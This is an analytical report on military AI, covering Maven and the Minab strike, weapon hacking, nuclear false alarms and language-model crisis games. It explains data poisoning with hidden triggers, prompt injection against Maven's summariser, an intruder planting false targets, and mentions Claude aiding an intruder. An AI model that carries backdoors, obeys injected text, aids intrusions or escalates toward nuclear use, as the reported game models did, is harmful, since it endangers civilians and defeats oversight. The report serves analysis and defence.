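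One school strike cannot show whether Maven makes American attacks more or less dangerous to civilians overall. In November 2026 The Intercept published an analysis of that question with Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

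The analysis compares civilian deaths before and after the military introduced the technology. That requires knowing the date of introduction, and Shabibi reports that many of these systems were in use years earlier than the public had known. Strikes once thought to predate the military's use of AI may therefore have come after it began.

Shabibi's main example is from October 2019, when American special forces raided Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

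In Barisha the software correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was treating the people in it as a threat, which Shabibi says was the commander's decision. But without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle. More accurate detection can therefore lead to more civilian deaths if people are not equally good at working out who they have found.

A rise in deaths after the introduction of Maven does not show that Maven caused it. The number of strikes, the location of the fighting and the risk to civilians that commanders would accept may all have changed at the same time. A stronger study would compare strikes planned with and without Maven in the same campaign, but the military holds the information outsiders would need to tell them apart.

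The analysis is more persuasive as a challenge to Maven's supporters. If they say the software protects civilians, they should be able to point to a lower rate of civilian deaths. A lack of such evidence does not mean the software has no benefit, but the Pentagon is much better placed than its critics to settle the matter.

### Who has answered for the strike

The officials from the inquiry said that some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In public, neither the United States nor Israel claimed the attack at first, and President Trump suggested that it was Iran's fault. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) recounts. On 14 July Trump still said that nobody would ever be able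 to say what had happened.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered a full investigation, which began in March. In May, he told Congress that he was committed to transparency. In September, officials said the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon's spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

CNN reported in July that the military had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, also citing CNN, wrote in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) that two phases of the review had confirmed American responsibility, but nobody had authorised the third. This review seems to be separate from Cooper's investigation, which would explain how one could be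 nearly finished while the other had stalled.

In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The elections took place on 3 November, and by early December the Pentagon had still not released the report.

A Palantir spokesperson quoted by the Los Angeles Times denied that the company was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and saw no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

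Palantir's statement probably describes its contract fairly, but it is less convincing as a complete answer, because some Maven users apparently thought the software did something it did not do. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some of them at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. It would be useful to know whether they had heard about this misunderstanding, and whether anyone at Palantir or in the military had told users what Maven would not check. A later section discusses whether a contractor can be liable in such a case.

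On 17 September the UN fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the day the school was hit, though Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It said that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence and that the United States had acted recklessly, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

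The finding of recklessness is harder to assess than the finding that the missiles were aimed at the school. A planner who had seen only the old record, and not the 2019 note, may honestly have believed the building was military. But senior people could still have been reckless if they knew many of their records were old and ordered a thousand strikes without allowing time to check them. The unreleased Pentagon report probably contains the best evidence of who knew what.

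Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings. In their published responses, they attacked the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and did not address the evidence about the school. The mission's report is not legally binding, but prosecutors could eventually use its findings in international courts.

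In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military had used AI in the strikes on Iran, and whether it would investigate the school attack as a war crime. On 13 July lawmakers again demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful".

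Both chambers have put clauses in their drafts of the annual defence bill to force the report's release. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the deadline does not start while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished, and the clause would not necessarily make the report public.

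Negotiators were still working on the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have signalled that they will investigate how the administration handled the war (IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*). They will then be able to issue subpoenas, which may make it harder for the Pentagon to withhold the report.

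## Weapons that can be hacked, sabotaged or deceived

Two missiles hit the school in Minab because a record was out of date, and there is no sign that anyone had tampered with it. An enemy with access to the right computer could plant a false record. States have used malicious software against nuclear programmes for about 20 years, and American test teams have repeatedly taken control of new weapons during trials. Attackers can also sometimes deceive an AI model without breaking into the computer it runs on.

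### Stuxnet and fast16

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was a malicious program aimed at Iran's uranium centrifuges. These machines spin gas at very high speed to separate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. The Hacker News (2026) calls Stuxnet the world's first known digital weapon. It took over the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges and changed their speed until parts failed, while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges, although the plant kept working.

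Stuxnet's makers had to know which controllers the plant used, how its centrifuges were arranged and which speeds would damage them. Most experts believe the United States and Israel were responsible for it.

Fast16 altered the results of engineering calculations without touching any machinery. According to Symantec's *Fast16*, it targeted two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate car crashes, explosions and the behaviour of materials. The security company SentinelOne described Fast16 in April 2026, about two decades after its makers wrote the oldest parts.

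Symantec found that fast16 acted only when the user was running a full-scale simulation of an explosion and the simulated material reached a density that uranium reaches only under the shock of an imploding nuclear bomb. Fast16 then made the program report pressures below the true values. Someone modelling a car crash on the same computer would have got correct results.

The program also copied itself to other computers on the same network. SentinelOne's researchers think the aim was to produce matching errors "across an entire facility". An engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on a colleague's computer would then have got the same wrong answer. Agreement between the Patriot stations in 2003 may have been misleading for a similar reason.

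Fast16's makers must have understood how physicists model an imploding bomb, which very few people do. They also had to know which software their victims used. Fast16 contained routines for up to ten versions of that software, so its makers probably followed the victims' updates for years.

It is unclear how well fast16 worked. Help Net Security writes that engineers saw no sign of anything wrong, but Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed that some numbers were no longer consistent. The makers seem to have added a routine for an older version of the software after covering a newer one, perhaps because suspicious users had gone back to the older version. Symantec thinks the tampering would probably have delayed a bomb whether or not the users noticed it.

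Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says that fast16 was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran. The evidence is circumstantial. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that a leaked collection of NSA hacking tools refers to fast16. The timing also fits, since around 2005 Iran was probably working on the centrifuges that Stuxnet later attacked (Reversemode, 2026). Symantec names neither the makers nor the victims.

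### How test teams took control of American weapons

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed how well American weapons withstand hackers. It drew on reports of tests between 2012 and 2017 in which military teams attacked weapons still in development. Nearly all the major weapons tested had flaws that an enemy could have used to stop them from carrying out their missions.

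In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams used default passwords they had found on the internet, which nobody had changed. One team could watch the operators' screens live, and another made a message appear that told users to insert two quarters to continue. In some cases, scanning alone shut down parts of a system, and one team had to stop for safety reasons.

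A Pentagon test official told GAO that a determined enemy could spend months or years breaking in, so the nine seconds matter less than they seem to. It is more worrying that the operators noticed so little. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". One system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

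Some programmes were slow to fix the flaws that testers found. One had corrected only one of 20 known flaws, and its officials blamed a contractor's error. Many officials believed their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity test. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers had received information an enemy would not have.

Test organisations and the NSA replied that real enemies have more time and money. Their reply is more convincing, because one test team had only 41 hours with a system and most teams imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. However, GAO did not name the weapons, and the military may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service.

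The testers didn't need AI for these attacks, but AI models could make them more common by helping less skilled people write and adapt their tools, as Claude did for the intruder in Monterrey. They would first have to reach the weapon. Officials told GAO that weapons typically have no direct connection to the internet, but GAO warned that attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers.

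### What has changed since 2018

Three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that programmes were doing or planning more tests during development. But three of the five contracts it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and contractors only have to deliver what the contract requires. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps issue guidance on including these requirements in contracts. The Army did so in 2022. The Navy and Marine Corps expect to finish theirs by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

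According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, fewer major programmes than a year earlier carried out key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant stage of development. Among programmes on a faster track, only four of 19 had done so or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. The Air Force plans to run two key tests on the B-52 bomber's new engines and two on its new radar only after production begins, when flaws are harder to fix.

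GAO also found that more programmes are applying "zero trust" principles, under which a network checks every request for access, even those from inside it. Most programmes still have no strategy for doing this throughout the weapon. GAO judged the timing of the tests against guidance from 2020, which the Pentagon has since replaced.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to shrink to 30 civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that DOT&E's cyber assessment programme fell from ten posts to five, then recovered to nine by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for reasons other than the staff cuts.

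Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. They streamlined some procedures, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staff warned that the armed forces could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires.

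### Three ways to make an AI-enabled weapon fail

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as other AI. Much of the public evidence about these weaknesses comes from civilian systems, because armies rarely publish their failures.

**Corrupting the data.** In laboratory experiments, researchers have repeatedly made models malfunction by adding a small number of doctored examples to their training data, a technique called data poisoning. A poisoned model may work normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For instance, a classifier could recognise every tank except those with a certain mark.

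An attacker can also change the records the model reads instead of the model itself. GAO's 2018 review reports that several teams in military tests could change or delete data in the systems they attacked, but it does not say whether any of those systems used AI. The strike on Minab showed how much harm one false record can do in combat, although the error did not come from an attacker. An army that discovered during a war that someone had deliberately corrupted its records would have good reason to keep it secret.

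An attacker can also mislead a weapon by changing what its camera, radar or navigation receiver picks up. Researchers have shown this with civilian AI, as in the Tesla case Hoffmann describes. Something similar can happen by accident, as with the radar interference in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown.

Deception of this kind is common in combat. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that drones rely on and broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, which make a drone miscalculate its position. False signals appear to have sent some Russian attack drones far off course. But these signals mostly fool ordinary navigation receivers, so they aren't evidence that anyone has deceived an AI model in battle.

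Drone makers have responded with software that uses a camera to navigate or follow a target. False radio signals have little effect on such a drone, so the enemy has more reason to try to fool the camera with decoys or camouflage.

Radio can also carry a cyberattack. In its report on fiscal year 2023, DOT&E wrote that "relatively simple" attacks by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions. It was apparently describing exercises or tests, in which its teams play the enemy.

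**Hiding instructions in text.** A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. In an attack called prompt injection, someone puts an instruction into an email or web page, and the model may follow it instead of the user's. Researchers have done this many times to commercial chatbots and AI agents, so the weakness is well established in civilian products. It is much less clear how well the attack would work in a military exercise or in combat.

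Armies now have systems that could be exposed to prompt injection. Maven, for example, uses language models to summarise documents. An enemy who expects the other side to intercept a message could include an instruction for the model. The damage would depend on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries might leave out that a building is now a clinic, but an analyst who read the original would notice. An AI agent that can edit a target list could do more harm before anyone checked.

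The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded work on these problems. Its GARD programme developed defences against deceptive inputs, and SABER, announced in 2025, is meant to create a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems to find their weaknesses. Such a team is badly needed. In its January 2025 annual report, published before the cuts to the office, DOT&E said that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies including AI and cyberattacks (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*).

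### An intruder who changes the target

The most dangerous use of these methods may be to make an army strike the wrong place. In the hypothetical hospital strike from the first section, the false coordinates could have come from an intruder in the targeting database instead of a careless clerk. The intruder's side would lose nothing and could accuse its enemy of a war crime.

Parts of this chain have happened separately:

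- **Getting in and changing data.** American test teams did this to weapons in development, sometimes without anyone noticing. They did not attack a live target database in wartime.
- **Showing people false information.** Stuxnet did this to the operators at the Iranian plant, and in 2026 hackers changed the data on operators' screens at some American facilities.
- **Passing a false record through the targeting process.** At Minab, an outdated record got past both the software and the human reviewers.

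None of these cases includes every step in the chain, and combining them makes the whole chain look easier than it is. The intruder would have to reach a secret network and understand how the army records its targets. The false target would also have to look plausible to anyone who compared it with a satellite image. Even then, the army might not attack it for months, or at all. Changing a live display just before a strike would avoid this delay, but other sensors might contradict the display.

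Making a strike fail would be easier than redirecting it to a chosen place. An intruder who wanted to protect a depot could delete its record or change its coordinates to those of an empty field. The strike could still kill people if there turned out to be anyone in the field.

Routine quality checks would probably miss a single record that an intruder had changed. If an army has 1,000 records and checks a random sample of 50, it has a 5% chance of finding that record. The same sample would easily reveal widespread neglect, because if 10% of all the records were out of date, about five of the 50 would be too.

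Testing systems separately can also miss vulnerabilities in how they connect. GAO noted in 2018 that the Pentagon mostly tested individual weapons, whereas attackers can move from one system to another. A more recent DOT&E report still describes gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test long-range strikes in which many networked systems work together.

### Telling an attack from an honest mistake

After a wrong strike, investigators may find a false record, software that processed it correctly and an officer who approved the result. They would find the same things whether a clerk made a mistake or an intruder changed the entry. In both cases, Santoro's test for telling bad data from a bad model would show that the data was bad, but not who introduced the error.

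A record's history is more useful. At Minab, old records and satellite images explain the error without an intruder. A planted entry would probably leave a different trail, such as a recent change that no authorised person remembers making. Investigators can see this only if the system logs every change and the intruder cannot alter the log. In several tests that GAO reviewed, the logs recorded the attack, but the operators had not read them. Keeping a copy of the logs and old records on a separate system would help.

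A poisoned or deceived model is harder to investigate. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, and there may be no line of code that is plainly wrong. Models that nobody has tampered with also make strange mistakes. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for examining the inside of such models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. If the developer kept the training data, investigators could retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the mistake disappears.

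Governments may also have reasons to mislead the public. A government that bombed a school by mistake could blame hackers. If hackers had deceived it into the strike, it might call the bombing its own mistake to avoid revealing that its weapons are vulnerable. Secrecy makes either story hard for outsiders to check, and sometimes for officials too. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that if hackers attacked a weapon, the intelligence agencies would not give the details to the people running that weapon's programme.

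## False nuclear alarms and AI in nuclear command

An intruder who can change a target list could also try to change what appears on the screens of a nuclear command post, where people may have only minutes to check the information. Nuclear command and control (NC3) is the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American and Soviet computers reported missile attacks that were not happening. These alarms show where false information can enter and how people recognised it, although nobody has blamed hackers or AI for them.

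### How the United States watched for missiles

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described how satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket engine and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. Something that fools a heat sensor usually won't fool a radar, so each could be used to check the other.

Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, combined the data. They sent the results to two Pentagon command posts and to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. These three posts also received data directly from sensors, but only from those that detected submarine-launched missiles.

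A missile fired from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, but one fired from a submarine near the coast could strike much sooner. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), one early system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a submarine launch.

Doubtful signals were common. The command posts held 78 conference calls about possible threats to North America in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980. More than 3,700 other calls dealt with harmless events or changes to the sensors. Officers called a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior people, only four times in the two years. They had never called the highest-level conference, which includes the president.

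One of the four began at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. A radar on the west coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land in the sea off Oregon. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, was on the call about the warning. Odom explained in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer considered bringing in the defense secretary but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom wrote that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (quoted in National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

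### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens. The screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

Officers began to notice contradictions within about a minute. The screens showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but working radars had detected no missiles and working satellites had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officers had judged the attack false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. By either time, missiles from the Soviet Union would still have been in flight,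 but a submarine's missiles might already have landed.

Ten fighter aircraft took off during the alarm, as did the plane from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) states that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's version is more believable because it comes from a secret memo written within two weeks of the alarm for a president who could easily have checked it. But Brown had an interest in making the system look safe.

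It is still unclear how the simulation got onto the screens. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software on its new computers when the simulated attack crossed into the live display. Newspapers at the time reported instead that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), reported that testers could not reproduce the failure, and he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

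The Pentagon banned staff from connecting the test computer to the live system unless they warned everyone concerned. It later built a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the incident but had not received funding for it.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines.

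The other command posts saw nothing at first. When false numbers reached the Pentagon, they made little sense. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that one display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already hit the United States. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and NORAD's warning screen, which received its data by a different route, stayed clear throughout.

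Everyone on the conference call soon believed the warning was false, but the Pentagon's duty officer still upgraded the call to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, this was to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the upgrade set off further precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong. The alarm lasted 33 minutes.

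The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Engineers installed a program to catch the error. On 6 June they ran the computers in the same configuration as before, hoping to reproduce the fault. It came back, and the new program did not stop it. The bomber crews started their engines again, even though staff at the command posts now knew the system could send false warnings. This second alert lasted 17 minutes.

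NORAD then replaced the line check with an ordinary test message and added a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously had no way of knowing. The posts kept a telephone line permanently open. The Strategic Air Command also told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, in most circumstances, before alerting the crews. These changes dealt with this fault, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that false reports had not stopped.

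Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Starting an engine is easy to reverse, and a bomber attack would have required many more steps. Brown also trusted the human safeguards but told Carter that the situation was "very serious", partly because officers who had seen too many false alarms might ignore a real one.

Neither judgement covers what the Soviet Union might have done. Its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter about the November alarm. When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, an unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have had much worse consequences during a crisis.

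### The story of the 3 a.m. call

The best-known story about these alarms concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom supposedly woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems had detected nothing.

The story of the call comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, who was repeating what Brzezinski had told him. Gates blamed the false alarm on exercise tapes, which suggests November 1979, and the National Security Archive accepted that date in 2012. But Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980.

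June fits better because that alarm began shortly before three in the morning in Washington, and the Archive later published a note in which Odom described listening to the warning conference "last night". A chip that turned zeros into twos could also explain the figure of 2,200, but not 250. Gates or Brzezinski may have merged the two incidents. The documents leave little doubt about the alarms, but the account of the minute before the call to Carter depends on one person's memory, retold years later.

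### September 1983: the Soviet satellites

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite appeared to detect a missile launch in the United States. A few minutes later the computer reported several more and automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite centre, had the crew check the equipment and software, and they found nothing wrong. But the satellite's pictures did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported a false alarm. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Americans would not start a war with only a few missiles, and that the satellite system, in service for less than a year, was unreliable. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

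Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Missiles from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would have had much less time to decide. But Soviet procedure did not require them to launch before the missiles landed. They could first issue a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order.

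Podvig found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, and thinks others would probably have recognised it as false even without Petrov. This is persuasive, but the absence of evidence counts for less than usual because hardly any Soviet documents are available and historians rely mainly on memoirs and interviews. For the same reason, it is hard to know how much the Soviet military learned from the incident.

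Lesser-known Soviet errors resemble the American ones. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site was showing it to a senior party official and ran the computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The system reported an attack from China. An army command post cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow it.

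### Where AI could enter

AI could enter nuclear command at several points without anyone giving it the power to launch a weapon.

The first is the sensors, where a model trained on decades of satellite data might recognise odd lighting or a falling rocket body better than the fixed rules of the 1980s did. Tired officers would then have fewer alarms to assess. But there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the model to recognise one from simulations, and it might do badly on anything the simulations left out. A sensor that ignores more harmless signals may also ignore a real launch. An attacker who poisoned the training data could make the model overlook a certain kind of missile.

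Software can also combine data from many sensors into a single picture, a process called data fusion. This saves time but may remove the check that worked best in past false alarms, because someone who sees only the combined picture cannot compare it with the underlying data. In 1979 and 1980, officers exposed the errors by comparing NORAD's summary with the sensor data, and in 1983 Petrov's crew compared the computer's warning with the images.

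A rough calculation shows why it matters that warning systems fail independently. Suppose that two separate systems each give a false sign of attack ten times a year, for five minutes at a time. If the errors are unrelated, both systems will be wrong at once about every 500 years. Now suppose that one AI model processes the data from both systems and, once a year, makes a mistake that puts the same false attack on both displays. Every year, the officers watching the displays will think that a second system has confirmed the attack.

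AI could also strengthen this check. A program could compare the summary with the raw data within seconds and warn the duty officer of any contradiction. Such a warning might have kept the bomber crews in their barracks in June 1980. Simple software could do much of this, but a language model might also search for innocent explanations. In January 1995, Russian radars raised an alarm over a Norwegian research rocket, most likely because Norway's advance notice had not reached the operators. A model with access to such notices could have found the one about the rocket.

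AI that advises leaders poses a different problem because it could make false alarms harder to recognise. The errors of June 1980 were easy to spot because the numbers jumped around and different screens showed conflicting figures. A language model given the same data might produce a calm, well-written paragraph explaining why some sensors had not yet detected the missiles. The leader would still make the decision, but based on a summary that made bad data look sensible. An enemy who hid instructions in the documents the model reads could also steer the summary. A well-designed model could instead make false alarms easier to recognise by listing the evidence against an attack and describing earlier false alarms.

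The June 1980 fault was in the communications, where a hacker could do similar damage. A hacker who altered NORAD's outgoing messages could have shown bomber commanders an attack while NORAD's own screen stayed clear. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of false data. A cyberattack could plausibly aim to send such a burst, because it could confuse the crews without being a convincing fake. After 1980 the command posts checked each other's data partly by telephone. If an intruder could get onto the line, software that imitates voices could make those calls less trustworthy. AI that monitors the network for unusual messages could help defenders.

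The likelihood of such an intrusion is unknown. American test teams have broken into many other weapon systems, as an earlier section describes, but governments do not publish comparable results for nuclear command. Nuclear command networks are harder to reach than a company's email, and an intruder would have to fool several independent systems at once, unless AI had already merged those systems.

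Better technology could also make false alarms more dangerous. Podvig thinks that Soviet operators dismissed false alarms partly because everyone knew the equipment was unreliable. Operators would not have that reason to doubt an AI system that had been right for ten years, so they might believe its first false alarm.

### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how language models reason in a crisis by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

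Each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models were given descriptions of them without numbers or a ranking. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that player.

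All three models crossed nuclear thresholds. Payne found that the "nuclear taboo", human leaders' strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons, did not restrain the models. They rarely launched full strategic attacks on the other country. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to give way. No model ever withdrew or made concessions, even when it was losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence.

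The models behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Claude won all its games against the other models without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Its results fit Payne's description of a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. These percentages come from very few games. Judging by the published win rates, Claude played six games of each kind against the other models, and GPT-5.2 played four without a deadline and eight with one.

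Earlier experiments had broadly similar results. Payne cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In another study that year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and American national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models responded considerably more aggressively than the experts, and their responses depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

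These games are weak evidence about what a model would advise a real president. The models played leaders, not advisers, and nobody questioned their choices. Every game produced a winner, so a model may have treated the crisis as a contest to win. People take risks in games that they wouldn't take in life, and Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison. Newer models now exist, and a military would presumably test and adapt a model before using it. The results are therefore almost no help in estimating the chance that AI advice would lead to a nuclear strike.

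The effect of deadlines is more informative because it compares each model with itself, with and without a time limit. If a time limit can turn a cautious model into an aggressive one, testing it in calm conditions will not show how it behaves during an alarm, when there are only minutes to decide. Leaders might also not realise that the wording of their question had changed the advice. The study by Lamparth and colleagues, which did include a human comparison, makes it less likely that this concern applies only to Payne's game.

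### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement between the two rivals was important, but it did not define control or provide a way to check compliance.

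In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and most nuclear-armed states did not support the resolution. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

A state could keep the promise that Biden and Xi made even if AI processed every signal, wrote every summary and ranked every option, as long as a person gave the final order. The 2022 pledge is broader because it also covers the information behind the decision, but it is harder to verify because outsiders cannot inspect the software in a nuclear command post.

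States may also see advantages in automation. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible, because people have less chance to back down. In the 1980s, Soviet planners similarly discussed a system that would launch missiles automatically if the leadership was dead and nuclear explosions had occurred, and they considered telling the enemy when they switched it on. According to Podvig, the idea did not win enough support, and the Soviet system never worked this way.

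### Why a human in the loop is not enough

People made the final decisions in each of these alarms, and made them well. But they had advantages that a rule requiring human control does not guarantee. They could check separate sources, they knew the equipment made mistakes, and in 1979, 1980 and 1983 there was no war under way that would have made an attack seem likely.

Even so, people sometimes followed the procedure instead of their own judgement. On 6 June 1980, officers sent bomber crews to their aircraft when a fault they had seen three days earlier recurred. The checklist required quick action on any sign of attack, and someone who only follows a checklist adds little protection against a false alarm. Automation bias would make people even less likely to question a warning from a system with an excellent record.

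More time to decide would help whether or not a state uses AI. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), Odom urged Brzezinski to support forces and communications that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his own choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Soviet planners had reached a similar conclusion, which is the main reason Podvig thinks the 1983 alarm was less dangerous than its reputation suggests.

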